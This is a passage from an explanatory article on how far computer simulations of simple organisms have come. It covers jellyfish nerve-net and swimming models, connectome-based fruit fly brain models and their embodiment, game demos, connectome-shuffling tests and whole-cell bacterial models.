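where g is the conductance when every channel is open, p is the fraction of channels open at that moment, and E is the voltage at which the current falls to zero. The team fitted 57 parameters at once to recordings in which experimenters had held a neuron at a series of fixed voltages and measured the current. The fit was close, though the recordings came from a different species, *Cyanea capillata*.

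The synapses of the motor net work in both directions, and a single incoming signal is enough to make a resting neuron fire, which explains why a wave spreads so reliably. After each spike, a neuron enters a refractory period during which it cannot fire again. This stops two connected neurons from setting each other off forever, as they might in an epileptic seizure. In the model the refractory period lasts about 20 milliseconds, and the signal returning from a neighbour arrives after about 7, too soon to have any effect.

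This pause results from one of the outward currents and from transmitter acting back on the cell that released it, a feedback that is the team's own hypothesis. The modellers did not write the pause itself into the equations. Without both, the pause shrinks to about 5 milliseconds, and the echo would arrive after it had ended. In real neurons of this type, the pause is somewhat longer, and no spike is possible for about 30 milliseconds of it.

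A simplified version of the model shows why the whole net is safe from seizures. Time runs in steps, and each neuron is resting, firing or recovering. A firing neuron makes each resting neighbour fire at the next step, then recovers for one step and returns to rest. If eight neurons, numbered 0 to 7, form a ring and neuron 0 fires at step 0, then neurons 1 and 7 fire at step 1, 2 and 6 at step 2, 3 and 5 at step 3, and 4 at step 4. Both neighbours of neuron 4 are then recovering, so the wave dies out after every neuron has fired exactly once. Pallasdies and colleagues proved that the same happens in any connected network.

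They could therefore reproduce the main behaviour of the motor net without a connectome. They scattered identical neurons over a disc representing a bell 4 centimetres across, drew each neuron as a straight line 5 millimetres long, and put a synapse wherever two lines crossed. The directions were random but biased to match what anatomists had seen. Near a rhopalium, most neurons point towards the centre of the bell, and between rhopalia most follow its edge. The worm can't be modelled this way because its neurons are specialised.

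Nobody had counted the neurons in a moon jelly's motor net, so the team estimated the number in two ways. Experimenters had found that synapses in *Cyanea* lie about 70 micrometres apart, so a 5-millimetre neuron has roughly 70. Simulated nets reached this density with about 8,000 neurons if the neurons' directions had the natural bias, and with about 5,000 if they had no bias. The second estimate used the delay between the near and far sides of the bell contracting, which is about 30 milliseconds in a real moon jelly of 3 to 4 centimetres. Nets of 4,000 neurons or more could match this delay. The team concluded that a 4-centimetre animal has on the order of 10,000 neurons, in line with the 5,000 to 20,000 that others have found in related species.

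They also repeated two of Romanes's operations in software. In one run they left the centre of the bell attached to the rim by only a small bridge, and in another they made 16 interleaved cuts. The wave got through both times. Asterisk's test for worm models also requires the right response to a disturbance, but these cuts are an easy case, because the proof guarantees that any net still in one piece will pass.

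For the muscles, the team assumed that each spike produces a standard twitch nearby. The strongest pull a muscle can exert depends on its length L:

F = F₀ · exp(−((L/L₀ − 1)/S)²)

F₀ is the greatest possible force, L₀ is the muscle's resting length and S is its sensitivity to changes in length. If S is 0.35, a muscle that has shortened by 35% can pull with only e⁻¹, or about 37%, of its full force. This loss of force stops the bell from collapsing. The modeled bell is a flat cross-section made of springs. Like a real jellyfish, the model has no muscles for opening the bell, which springs back when the swimming muscles relax.

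The simulated jellyfish swims, shedding a pair of vortices when its bell contracts and another pair when it relaxes, as real moon jellies do. Its width and height also change in the right order. Its speed is less accurate, because the model quickly stops while its bell reopens, whereas a real moon jelly keeps moving forward. Adjusting the bell's size and the stiffness of the springs did not fix this. The cause is probably that the model is two-dimensional, so its vortices drift up under the bell instead of leaving as an expanding ring, as they do in open water. An earlier three-dimensional model by other researchers did not have this problem.

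### Steering with two nets

The team then added the diffuse net, which they assumed controls a small band of muscles at the edge of the bell. These muscles stiffen the edge when they contract. If a rhopalium triggers both nets at once, the edge on its side stiffens as the swimming muscles there contract. The far edge stays flexible because the slow wave hasn't reached it. The model then turns towards the rhopalium that fired, much as real moon jellies do.

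This is the wrong response to a rock or a predator, since the rhopalium nearest the threat is the one likely to fire. Pallasdies and colleagues found a way out by starting the slow wave first. With a long enough head start, the near edge has already begun to relax when the swimming muscles contract, and the far edge stiffens in its place. The model then turns away. It turns most sharply when both waves reach the far side together, which requires

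delay = T_slow − T_fast

where each T is the time a wave needs to reach the opposite side. The fast wave takes about 35 milliseconds in the model. If the slow one took 155, the best delay would be 120 milliseconds.

Real jellyfish keep their distance from rock walls, but the delay mechanism is a prediction. The team proposed testing it by recording from both nets while filming an animal swim. It is also unclear how a rhopalium would produce the right delay. The model leaves out the pacemakers and the senses, so the researchers have to trigger the nets themselves. It shows how a moon jelly could turn, but it doesn't include anything that could decide to turn.

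Alexander Hoover simulated a three-dimensional jellyfish bell and sent a band of muscle tension around it in both directions from one point. The bell turned towards that point, as real ones do. He imposed the muscle tension directly, so his model has a realistic body but no nervous system.

### A ring that falls into step

Some hydrozoan jellyfish swim by jet propulsion, squeezing water out of a deep bell. To swim straight, they should contract the muscles all around the bell at nearly the same time, even when the stimulus reaches only one side. *Neuronal Synchronization and Bidirectional Activity Spread Explain Efficient Swimming* (Pallasdies, Norton and colleagues, 2025) investigates how *Polyorchis penicillatus* coordinates these contractions.

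Their model has 12 parallel loops of neurons around the edge of the bell. Gap junctions join each neuron to the next one in its loop, and others link neighbouring loops at random points. The full version has 6,480 neurons in the ring and 11,136 in total, though these figures come from the spacing the modellers chose, not from a count of real cells. The muscle cells also have gap junctions, so a contraction can spread from cell to cell without input from the nerves.

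The strength of the synapses between nerve and muscle determines how the contraction spreads. If the synapses are very strong, the muscle fires wherever the nerve signal arrives, and the contraction takes 82 milliseconds to reach the far side. If they are very weak, the muscle first fires at the far side, and the contraction takes 155 milliseconds to travel all the way back through the muscle.

Intermediate synapses do better than both. Near the stimulus, the 12 loops fire at slightly different moments, so their signals reach the muscle too spread out to trigger it. As the wave travels, the gap junctions pull the loops into step. At some fraction x of the way to the far side, the signals coincide closely enough to make the muscle fire. The contraction then runs forwards with the nerve signal, which takes 82 · (1 − x) milliseconds, and backwards through the muscle, which takes 155 · x. The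 ring finishes contracting soonest when the two times are equal:

155 · x = 82 · (1 − x), so x = 82/237 ≈ 0.35

Both waves then take about 54 milliseconds. In the simulation the time was slightly shorter, just under 50 milliseconds, because the passing nerve signal had already partly excited the muscle cells on the way back.

Opposite sides of the bell also contract closer to the same time, so the circuit turns an uneven stimulus into an almost symmetrical stroke. In simulated water, the bell travelled furthest and turned least when the synapses had roughly the strength that made it contract fastest.

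The model also explains an old puzzle. Recordings from 1982 showed that neurons near the stimulus have long spikes, yet the muscles beside them respond weakly. Some researchers thought short spikes made the synapses more effective. In the model, these muscles respond weakly because the loops have not yet synchronised. When the team triggered the ring with one strong pulse, which does not produce long spikes, the muscles still fired in the same pattern.

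The simulated nerve cells are based on fits to recordings, but the modellers set the muscle parameters by hand and had to estimate how the nerves running inwards from the ring connect to muscle. They left out the outer nerve ring, which handles the senses, and a flap of muscle that helps the animal turn. They did not use a measured connectome, but they argue that the synchronisation should survive different wiring as long as the connections are placed irregularly.

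The simulation's settings also show that computing the water's motion would grow fastest in a more realistic version. The water occupies a grid of 150 × 300 = 45,000 cells, which the computer updates 100,000 times for each simulated second. Adding a third dimension of 150 cells would raise the total to 6.75 million cells without adding any neurons. If simulating a swimming jellyfish requires more computing power, the water may therefore account for more of the increase than the neurons.

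### Feeding and learning

These swimming models leave out much of a jellyfish's behaviour, such as how *Clytia* feeds. When a tentacle catches a shrimp, the animal stops swimming, folds that part of the bell inwards and bends its mouth to meet the food. Weissbourd, Momose and colleagues (2021), in *A genetically tractable jellyfish model for systems and evolutionary neuroscience*, bred animals in which a drug kills one class of neurons, about a tenth of the total. The treated jellyfish swam normally and still crumpled up in defence, but could no longer fold the bell to pass food to the mouth.

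In another strain, the same neurons glowed when active. Wedge-shaped groups of them lit up together where the bell was folding. The team imaged the whole animal, but only one class of neurons glowed, so the recording fell far short of covering the whole nervous system. The team held many of the jellyfish still in a gel to get clear signals from single cells.

Weissbourd and colleagues simulated the activity of this feeding network. They built spiking networks with different wiring rules and adjusted each to match the measured width of a typical burst of activity and the measured share of neurons that were active in it. The network that matched best combined fixed groups of neurons with connections between neighbours. But the model produces only bursts of activity, and doesn't simulate the muscle folding or the shrimp being passed to the mouth.

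Feeding also depends on the animal's condition. Jellyfish that had gone 24 hours without food passed shrimp to their mouths faster than well-fed ones, and the spontaneous folding that *Clytia* shows between meals stopped during spawning. When several shrimp arrived at once, the jellyfish usually dealt with them one at a time. A model of a whole *Clytia* would need to include hunger, reproduction and some way of choosing between competing actions. As Cunningham and colleagues note, researchers have not yet identified which genetic type of neuron makes *Clytia* swim, and the animal keeps adding neurons as it grows. Even a perfect wiring diagram would therefore become outdated as the animal grew.

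Learning is even harder to model. Until recently, many biologists doubted that jellyfish could associate one event with another. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, a 2021 review, found almost no good evidence for such learning in cnidarians, the group that includes jellyfish, corals and sea anemones. It cited one positive report, in a sea anemone, but later work had failed to replicate that result.

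In 2023 Jan Bielecki and colleagues reported that the box jellyfish *Tripedalia cystophora* can learn to avoid obstacles. This fingernail-sized animal hunts among mangrove roots and has 24 eyes, six on each of its four rhopalia. Oceanbites' *Thinking out of the box* describes how the researchers put jellyfish in a round tank with striped walls that imitated the roots. The animals never hit the wall when the stripes were black and white, but they often did when the stripes were grey and white, which look more like roots in muddy water. Within minutes they began to keep further away. By the end, their average distance from the wall had risen by half, and they made four times as many sharp turns to avoid it.

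Bielecki's team also tested a single rhopalium cut from the animal. At first, it did not respond to a moving grey bar. The researchers then paired the bar with a weak electric shock to stand in for a collision, and after a few minutes the rhopalium began to send the rapid signals that would make an intact animal swerve. According to Advanced Science News' *Box jellyfish show surprising ability to learn without a brain*, five training sessions were enough, and unpaired bars and shocks did not make the rhopalium more responsive than usual. This control matters because a shock alone might have made the tissue more excitable. *Associative learning* (2023), a commentary in the journal that published the experiment, notes that nobody had previously shown convincingly that cnidarians could learn to act for a desired outcome.

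Scientific American's *These Adorable Jellyfish Show Learning Doesn’t Even Require a Brain* reports that just 1,000 neurons are active at a time. Both swimming models have more neurons than that, but neither could learn to avoid a wall because their synapses keep the same strength however often the animal swims. To add learning, a modeller would need to know what changes inside a rhopalium during training, which Bielecki's team had not yet studied at the level of cells.

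Researchers are also modelling cnidarians that never become jellyfish. *Hydra*, a freshwater polyp, is small and transparent, and experimenters have recorded nearly all of its neurons at once, which nobody had done in the worm by 2025. Pallasdies and colleagues describe a 2023 model of parts of its nerves and muscles that reproduces some of its behaviour. A 2008 model reproduced the spread of excitation through the nerve net of a coral.

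### Can computers simulate a jellyfish?

Whether computers can simulate a jellyfish depends on the behaviour and how closely the model must match it. They can simulate swimming if the model only has to get the movement of the bell and the direction of travel roughly right. If the model must also match a moon jelly's speed throughout a stroke, the 2019 model fails, although the three-dimensional work suggests that the error comes more from the simulated water than from the simulated neurons.

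The choice of standard matters a great deal when simulating learning. Suppose a programmer writes a simulated jellyfish that turns away from grey stripes at a certain distance and increases that distance a little after every collision. With the right numbers, it could reproduce the averages from Bielecki's tank. It would count as a simulation in the loose sense, but it would contain nothing resembling a rhopalium and would barely help a biologist understand how the animal learns.

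Sceptics presumably mean a model built from the animal's neurons that swims, feeds, avoids obstacles, gets hungry and learns. By that standard they were still right in 2025, when Pallasdies and colleagues wrote that simulating complete jellyfish with all their neurons "seems feasible in the near future". Modelling thousands of cells with one design of neuron has helped most with swimming, where nearly all the neurons in a net do the same thing. *Clytia* has more than a dozen apparent types of neuron, and biologists do not yet know what most of them do.

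## The fruit fly

A fruit fly's nervous system, unlike the moon jelly's swimming net, has thousands of types of neuron, so its modellers need a connectome. In 2024 the FlyWire project, led from Princeton, published the wiring of an entire adult *Drosophila melanogaster* brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synaptic connections.

To make the map, researchers stained a female fly's brain with heavy metals, cut it into very thin slices and imaged them with an electron microscope. Software traced each neuron from slice to slice. People then spent 33 person-years correcting the software's mistakes, according to the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). Such maps are getting much cheaper. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that each neuron in the original worm map cost $16,500, compared with roughly $100 in recent work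 on larval zebrafish.

Flies also suit this approach better than mammals do. Mineault points out that the wiring varies little from fly to fly and determines much of what a fly does, whereas the mammalian cortex depends more on learning. For example, one ring of neurons works as the fly's compass, with activity moving around the ring to track the fly's turns. But the wiring map still omits most of what modellers had to guess for the worm.

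### A brain with one fitted number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tried the simplest guess, which is that all the cells are alike. They modelled 127,400 neurons as identical leaky integrate-and-fire cells, each resting at −52 millivolts and firing at −45. The strength w of a connection came almost directly from the map:

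w = s · n · 0.275 millivolts

Here n is the number of synapses from one cell to the other, and s is +1 if the sending cell excites and −1 if it inhibits. The team inferred s from the sending cell's transmitter, which other researchers had predicted from the microscope images. The only free parameter was the 0.275, which the team chose so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would make MN9, a feeding neuron, fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They took every other electrical value from earlier fly studies.

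A spike doesn't raise the receiving cell's voltage by w at once. It adds w to an input that fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, and the voltage follows that input with a time constant of 20. Solving the two equations shows that a lone spike lifts the voltage by at most about 16% of w. A cell has to rise 7 millivolts to fire, so one spike is enough only if it arrives through about 160 synapses. Repeated spikes add up. At 100 spikes a second, the average input is

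n · 0.275 · 100 · 0.005 = 0.1375 · n millivolts

which reaches 7 when n is about 51. The synapse counts therefore largely determine which cells can make which others fire, and how hard they have to work to do it.

Simulating one second of taste took about five minutes on a single processor thread. This is about 300 times slower than a real fly, but any university laboratory could run it.

The team started with feeding because the map contains the whole circuit, from the taste neurons to the motor neurons. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, a jointed mouthpart, and the motor neuron MN9 lifts the largest segment. The fit guaranteed that MN9 would respond to sugar in the model, so only the model's predictions about other cells were a test. Experimenters already knew ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger proboscis extension. In the model, all ten responded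 and eight could activate MN9. The model was worse at identifying the cells a fly needs to extend its proboscis. Of five such types, only three cut MN9's firing by more than 20%, the team's threshold, when silenced.

A larger test covered 106 types of neuron in the feeding region. The team bred flies in which red light activates one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model predicted that 11 types would drive MN9, and 10 of them moved the proboscis. Four of the 95 types it predicted would not drive MN9 also moved the proboscis.

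Taste neurons with a receptor called Ir94e respond to low salt, and earlier work suggested that they attract the fly. The model instead predicted that they inhibit MN9, but can't fully silence it when the sugar signal is strong. Experiments on living flies confirmed both predictions. This is a better result than most in the field. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* notes that most published connectome models have predicted simple functions that biologists already understood from recordings.

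The team had fitted the constant to feeding, so grooming was an independent check. Flies use their front legs to clean their antennae when touch neurons there detect a disturbance. The team activated 147 of these neurons in the model and recovered the main cells of the known grooming circuit. Two groups of touch neurons connect directly to one of those cells, aBN1, through 103 and 78 synapses. Based on these counts alone, both groups should activate aBN1. Only the first group activated it strongly, both in the model and in recordings from flies, probably because the second group also excites three cells that inhibit aBN1. When the team silenced those three cells in the model, the second group activated aBN1 too, but they had not yet tried this in a fly.

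### 91% or 95%?

Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% agreed with experiment. Press reports, including one in Futurism, give 95%. That number may come from the red-light test, where the model was right about 101 of 106 types, or 95%.

Both figures make the model look better than it is, because only 14 of the 106 types of neuron in that test moved the proboscis. A model that always predicted no movement would have been right about the other 92, or 87%. Without this test, the overall accuracy falls to 84%, which is still impressive for a model with one fitted number.

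The exact value of that number has little effect on accuracy, which was 85% with synapses 30% weaker and 88% with synapses 30% stronger. The team's assumption about glutamate matters more. Glutamate can either excite or inhibit neurons in flies, but the team treated it as always inhibitory. When they made it excitatory instead, bitter and Ir94e neurons no longer suppressed feeding.

The errors also show what the model lacks. Its neurons stay silent until something drives them, so inhibiting an idle cell has no effect. This may be why the model failed on the cell type Phantom, which seems to trigger proboscis extension by inhibiting another inhibitory cell. The model also failed on Usnea, probably because this cell type uses neuropeptides. When the team disabled a gene in Usnea cells that is needed to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if those cells were silent. Neuropeptides therefore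 make the fly harder to simulate, as they do the worm, though the fly's feeding and grooming circuits seem to depend on them less. Shiu and colleagues expect their model to do badly wherever neuropeptide signalling is extensive, and they do not trust its absolute firing rates.

### Eon Systems gives the model a body

The 2024 model had no proboscis for a spike in MN9 to move. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called this the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". He also told viewers they were watching a copy of a biological brain making a body move. His announcement, reprinted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, repeats the 95% figure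 for the brain model.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the company's virtual fly as an integration of existing parts. The brain is the model by Shiu and colleagues. The body is NeuroMechFly, a model with 87 joints that engineers in Lausanne built from an X-ray scan of a real fly. It moves in a physics simulator. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes events in the virtual world to sensory neurons in the brain model, calculates the response, and moves the body until the next update.

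A fly's brain controls its body mainly through over 1,000 descending neurons, which run down to the nerve cord. Eon Systems' program reads out only a handful of them. DNa01 and DNa02 control steering, oDN1 controls forward speed, and a few others trigger grooming. For feeding, the program reads MN9, a motor neuron.

These choices have some basis in biology. Recordings from both copies of DNa02, described in *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, show that a fly's turning speed depends linearly on the difference between them:

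turning speed = k · (right − left)

where right and left are the activity of the two copies. But someone still has to decide how strongly the virtual body should respond, and Eon Systems acknowledges setting such values by hand, somewhat arbitrarily.

The brain model influences where the fly goes and how fast, while a separate controller works out how to move the legs. For this, Eon Systems slightly modified existing NeuroMechFly controllers, which learned to walk by imitating real flies. The company compares this approach to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. The shortcut is sensible for a demonstration, but it makes the realistic walking in the video poor evidence for a realistic brain.

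Vision contributes even less. The team connected a separate model of 64 visual cell types to the brain, but Eon Systems calls its activity somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does. The virtual fly finds its food by taste cues. It doesn't flee from approaching objects, although the brain model activates the neurons for escape when run without a body.

The brain model also has no plasticity, so the fly can't learn from experience, and it has hardly any equivalent of hunger or hormones. The simulation also leaves out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. A later map of the brain and cord together, described in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals*, suggests that local loops control the body's movements and that central brain regions influence them only weakly, perhaps as "supervisors".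 If so, Eon's trained controllers replaced much of what controls movement in a real fly.

Whether this counts as an emulation depends on the standard. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which Shiu co-authored, requires a minimal brain emulation to have diverse cell types, so a brain of identical neurons arguably doesn't qualify. Shiu told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that the fly is "not a full blown copy" and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name.

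Outsiders could check only part of the work. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon had released code for the brain model, which was based on the 2024 paper, but not for the new part, the link between brain and body. One blogger, annoyed by this, rebuilt some of the fly from the company's description. *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* reports that this took about three days.

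### Walking without a fly's brain

The virtual fly that Vaxenburg and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025 can walk and fly without a connectome. Eon's fly did not fly, although it had 50 million synapses. The controllers in Vaxenburg's fly take steering signals as input and work out the movements. They were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries movements and adjusts itself to earn more reward. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, describe the usual controllers for such bodies as generic artificial neural networks or hand-designed rhythm generators.

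Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made the same point with a "digital sphinx", a virtual fly body connected to the nervous system of *C. elegans*. Her team posted it two weeks after Eon's announcement. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs, and the sphinx walked. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist who did not take part, told The Transmitter that even 300 neurons produce activity rich enough for a trained network to turn into leg movements.

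Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia research campus thinks any random network might make the NeuroMechFly body walk if connected the way Eon connected its brain model. This is a strong objection to the walking but a weaker one to the grooming, because virtual dust triggers cleaning in Eon's fly through a circuit that Shiu's team had tested in living flies, and nobody trained the brain model to produce that response. It is also unclear exactly how Eon connected the parts. The Transmitter reports that the company used deep reinforcement learning, but the company's account describes imitation learning and hand-set values.

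### The male fly learns to play Doom

On 3 September 2026 a team led by Janelia published a second major map in *Cell*, this time of a male fly. It includes the nerve cord as well as the brain, so a modeller can follow signals to the motor neurons. Greg Jefferis, a neuroscientist quoted by Janelia, said that it "lets us get from eyes to legs in one go". Its roughly 166,700 neurons made it the largest brain map by number of neurons, and it has 125 million synaptic connections, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*.

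Google's *5 amazing visuals* reports 11,691 types of neuron in the fly, an average of about 14 neurons per type, compared with two for most types in the worm. A measurement of one fly neuron therefore applies to several times as many cells as a measurement of one worm neuron.

Within days, programmers had connected the map to video games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes a project by the software engineer Alex Wormuth in which each frame of the shooting game Doom stimulates the sensory neurons, and the resulting activity controls the player. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine cells as reinforcement. The simulated fly could not learn from this if its synapses were fixed, as they are in the model of Shiu and colleagues, so the programmer also has to add a rule for how dopamine changes synapses.

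Jessica Paquette used the same map to play Super Mario 64. In her clip, Mario jumps around and repeatedly bumps into walls. Others made the simulated fly strike poses to musical tones, fly around in Minecraft, and play Beat Saber, a game where the player slices blocks in time to music.

Mineault examined the projects whose source he could find and concluded that most don't show a full loop from sensation to movement. The developer of the Beat Saber demonstration said it was overtrained on one track and didn't generalise to others. It also made little use of what the fly saw. Other projects train a very flexible program on top of the connectome, or train the connectome itself. He finds these "cool" but says the connectome is then "beside the point".

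His objection applies even if the simulated neurons are active and affect the controls. As in the reservoir computing experiments with worm connectomes, a trained output layer can use almost any fixed network, as long as different game frames produce different patterns of activity, so a viewer couldn't tell from the video whether the network was a fly's brain or random wiring.

### Shuffling the connectome

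A shuffled connectome would show whether the wiring matters. The experimenter takes two connections, say from neuron a to b and from c to d, and replaces them with a to d and c to b. Every neuron keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing connections, but the partners change. After enough swaps, the network still has the fly's overall statistics but no longer has its circuits. The experimenter then trains the shuffled version from scratch, with as much training as the original had, and compares the two.

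If the original and shuffled versions play Doom equally well, the fly's particular wiring contributed nothing to the performance. If the shuffled version is clearly worse, the wiring did help, although this alone doesn't show that the model works like a fly. The test has to measure how well the fly plays, averaged over several shuffles, and not just whether its behaviour changes, because rewiring almost any network changes its output. Wormuth and Paquette have published their code, so other programmers could run this test on their projects.

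Researchers have tried versions of the shuffling test on three kinds of fly model, with different results. Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the connection strengths in their model. Activating the sugar neurons activated the motor neuron MN9 in every run with the true strengths, but in only 1 run out of 100 with shuffled ones. The model has no trained output layer that could have compensated for the shuffling. A stricter test would choose a new scaling constant for the connection strengths in each shuffled model, because the team had chosen theirs, 0.275, to make the unshuffled model respond to sugar.

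Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, found no such effect in a trained model of fly vision with 45,669 neurons. The task was to tell which way an edge was moving. In the first comparison, the real wiring had an error of 0.514 after five training steps, compared with 0.698 for a random network, but both networks had started from settings already trained on the real connectome. When Dhiman started both from scratch, the difference in error vanished. The connectome still had slightly lower activity than the random network, but not lower than a network shuffled by swaps.

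The result about error is fairly convincing, but the one about activity is weaker. Dhiman made 250,000 swaps in each shuffled network. Each swap changes two of the network's roughly 1.5 million connections, so at least two thirds of the fly's wiring was still intact. He also stopped after five or ten training steps, too early to know what either network could eventually learn.

Jin and colleagues got a more favourable result for the connectome. They used the fly's brain wiring as a controller for the virtual body that Vaxenburg and colleagues had built. The connections stayed fixed, while training adjusted the properties of each neuron and the networks that handle input and output. The controller first learned by copying an ordinary artificial network that could already walk, and then improved by reinforcement learning. The team trained three alternatives in the same way and measured how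 far each virtual fly strayed from the intended direction, in degrees:

| Controller | Slow straight walk | Fast walk with the sharpest turn |
|---|---|---|
| Fly connectome | 4.96 | 8.29 |
| Connectome shuffled by swaps | 7.84 | 13.55 |
| Ordinary neural network | 6.76 | 13.90 |
| Random network | 12.11 | 125.36 |

The real wiring performed best in every condition. The comparison favoured it by using the fly's synapse counts as its connection strengths, while every connection in the shuffled and random networks had the same strength. But Jin and colleagues report that the real wiring still performed better than the alternatives when they removed its strengths. Symmetry might also explain the result, because random swaps destroy the match between the left and right halves of the brain, and any symmetrical network might steer better. Shuffling both halves in the same way would test this.

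The fly with shuffled wiring still walked, with an error of less than 14 degrees on the hardest turn. So a video of a simulated fly walking can't show that its connectome contributes to the walking. The fly's real wiring may well help a controller learn, which would interest engineers, but that wouldn't mean the fly had been copied.

### A fly in Minecraft, with help from GPT-6 Astra

The Minecraft fly attracted attention mostly because it was made so quickly. *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, credits it to Evan Smith, a graduate student at the Georgia Institute of Technology, working with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. According to the headline, it took him two days.

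The article counts that time from the day the map appeared in *Cell* to the day Smith's fly appeared in the game, so it doesn't measure how long he worked. Elsewhere it says only that the work took less than a week. He could also have started earlier, since the mapping team had released a preprint in October 2025. According to 凤凰网, Smith wrote in his post that the first version was still in development, that he had made it with GPT-6 Astra, and that he would release the code soon. Until he does, nobody else can tell how much of the fly's movement comes from the connectome or how much of the program the AI wrote.

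Paquette's Mario project is better evidence of what the AI can do. She published her code and wrote that it was "100% vibe coded with GPT Astra", meaning that she described what she wanted and the AI wrote the program. By her account, an AI system can now write all the code that connects a map of 166,700 neurons to a video game. That takes real programming skill, because the program has to load the map, simulate the cells, turn images into neural input and turn neural activity into button presses.

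凤凰网 contrasts Smith's fly with OpenWorm's many years of work on a far smaller nervous system. But OpenWorm was attempting a much more detailed model with too little data, while Smith had a finished map, a published method for simulating neurons and a ready-made game world. The blogger who rebuilt part of Eon's fly in three days had similar advantages. So it is hard to say how much of the speed was due to the AI and how much to a decade of other people's work.

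None of these projects shows an AI system discovering how a fly works. For that, the AI would have to predict something biologists don't yet know, such as the effect of silencing a particular neuron, and an experiment in a living fly would have to confirm it. Shiu and colleagues made and confirmed such a prediction about Ir94e neurons. An AI that can build and run many versions of a model could speed up the search for such predictions, but it can't supply the measurements that the map lacks.

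The projects nevertheless cast some doubt on the claim that simulating simple organisms must come before human-level AI. Developers are already using GPT-6 Astra, which is not a simulated organism, to build crude simulations of organisms. If AI systems take over more of this work, advanced AI may arrive before the first convincing simulation of a fly and help to build it.

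## The single cell

A bacterium has no neurons, so a simulation of one starts from its genes, molecules and chemical reactions instead of a wiring diagram. A *whole-cell model* tries to include the function of every gene. In March 2026 a group at the University of Illinois published a simulation of a bacterium that grows, copies its DNA and divides. A sceptic would call the cell an even lower bar than the worm, because it is only one of a worm's parts, but modellers have got further with cells than that argument suggests.

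### How a whole-cell model works

The processes inside a cell differ so much that no single kind of equation suits them all. *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype* (Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues, 2012) therefore divides its model of the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium* into 28 submodels. One covers metabolism, the reactions that turn food into energy and building material. Others cover transcription (copying a gene into RNA), translation (building a protein from the RNA), the copying of DNA, and cell division.

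For metabolism they used flux-balance analysis, which requires a list of what each reaction consumes and produces but few measurements of how fast the enzymes work:

S · v = 0, with v chosen to make growth as fast as possible

Here v is the list of reaction rates, and each row of the table S records how much of one substance every reaction makes or uses up. Setting the product Sv to zero means that no substance piles up or runs out. Many sets of rates satisfy this condition, so the computer picks the one that gives the fastest growth within set limits.

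RNA breakdown needs different mathematics, because a cell may have only a few copies of a given RNA and each breaks at a random moment. If the half-life is two minutes, the chance that a copy breaks in any one second is 1 − 2^(−1/120), or about 0.6%. A cell with ten copies loses the first after about 17 seconds on average, but sometimes after 2 and sometimes after 50, so two simulated cells that start out identical soon differ.

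The submodels affect one another through 16 shared variables, which include the number of each kind of molecule and the cell's mass and shape. For each second of simulated time, the program divides the shared molecules among the submodels, runs each submodel separately, and updates the totals. Suppose the cell has 1,000 molecules of ATP, which carries energy, and transcription could use 300 while translation could use 900. If the program shares them in proportion to demand, transcription gets 250 and translation gets 750, so both slow down. A shortage in one process can hold back another without an equation linking them directly. The method assumes that the processes hardly influence one another within one second.

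### A parasite with 525 genes

Karr and colleagues chose *M. genitalium*, which infects the human urinary and genital tract, because its genome is so small. They took more than 1,900 measured values from over 900 publications. The program is nearly 3,000 pages of code, according to the review *Multi-scale models of whole cells*.

Each run follows one cell until it divides. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* puts the computing time at about 10 hours, roughly as long as the real bacterium takes to divide, while *Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge* gives about one day on a single processor core. Karr and colleagues simulated 192 normal cells and 3,011 with a gene deleted. At one core-day each, these runs would have taken about 25 days on their 128-core cluster.

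The model reproduced the bacterium's doubling time and chemical composition, but the team had used those data to build it. Some of the independent checks were loose. For example, the team compared the predicted concentrations of small molecules with two datasets from a different bacterium, *Escherichia coli*. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the measurements for every molecule in one dataset and for 70% of those in the other.

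Deleting genes was a harder test. The model classed 284 genes as essential and 117 as dispensable, and agreed with earlier experiments 79% of the time. A rule that called every gene essential would be about as accurate. It would be right 73% of the time, because *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* counts 382 of the 525 genes as essential, or about 80% of the time if the test covered only the 480 or so genes that code for proteins. Unlike that rule, the model identified some dispensable genes, and Karr and colleagues calculated odds of less than one in ten million that its agreement with experiment was luck.

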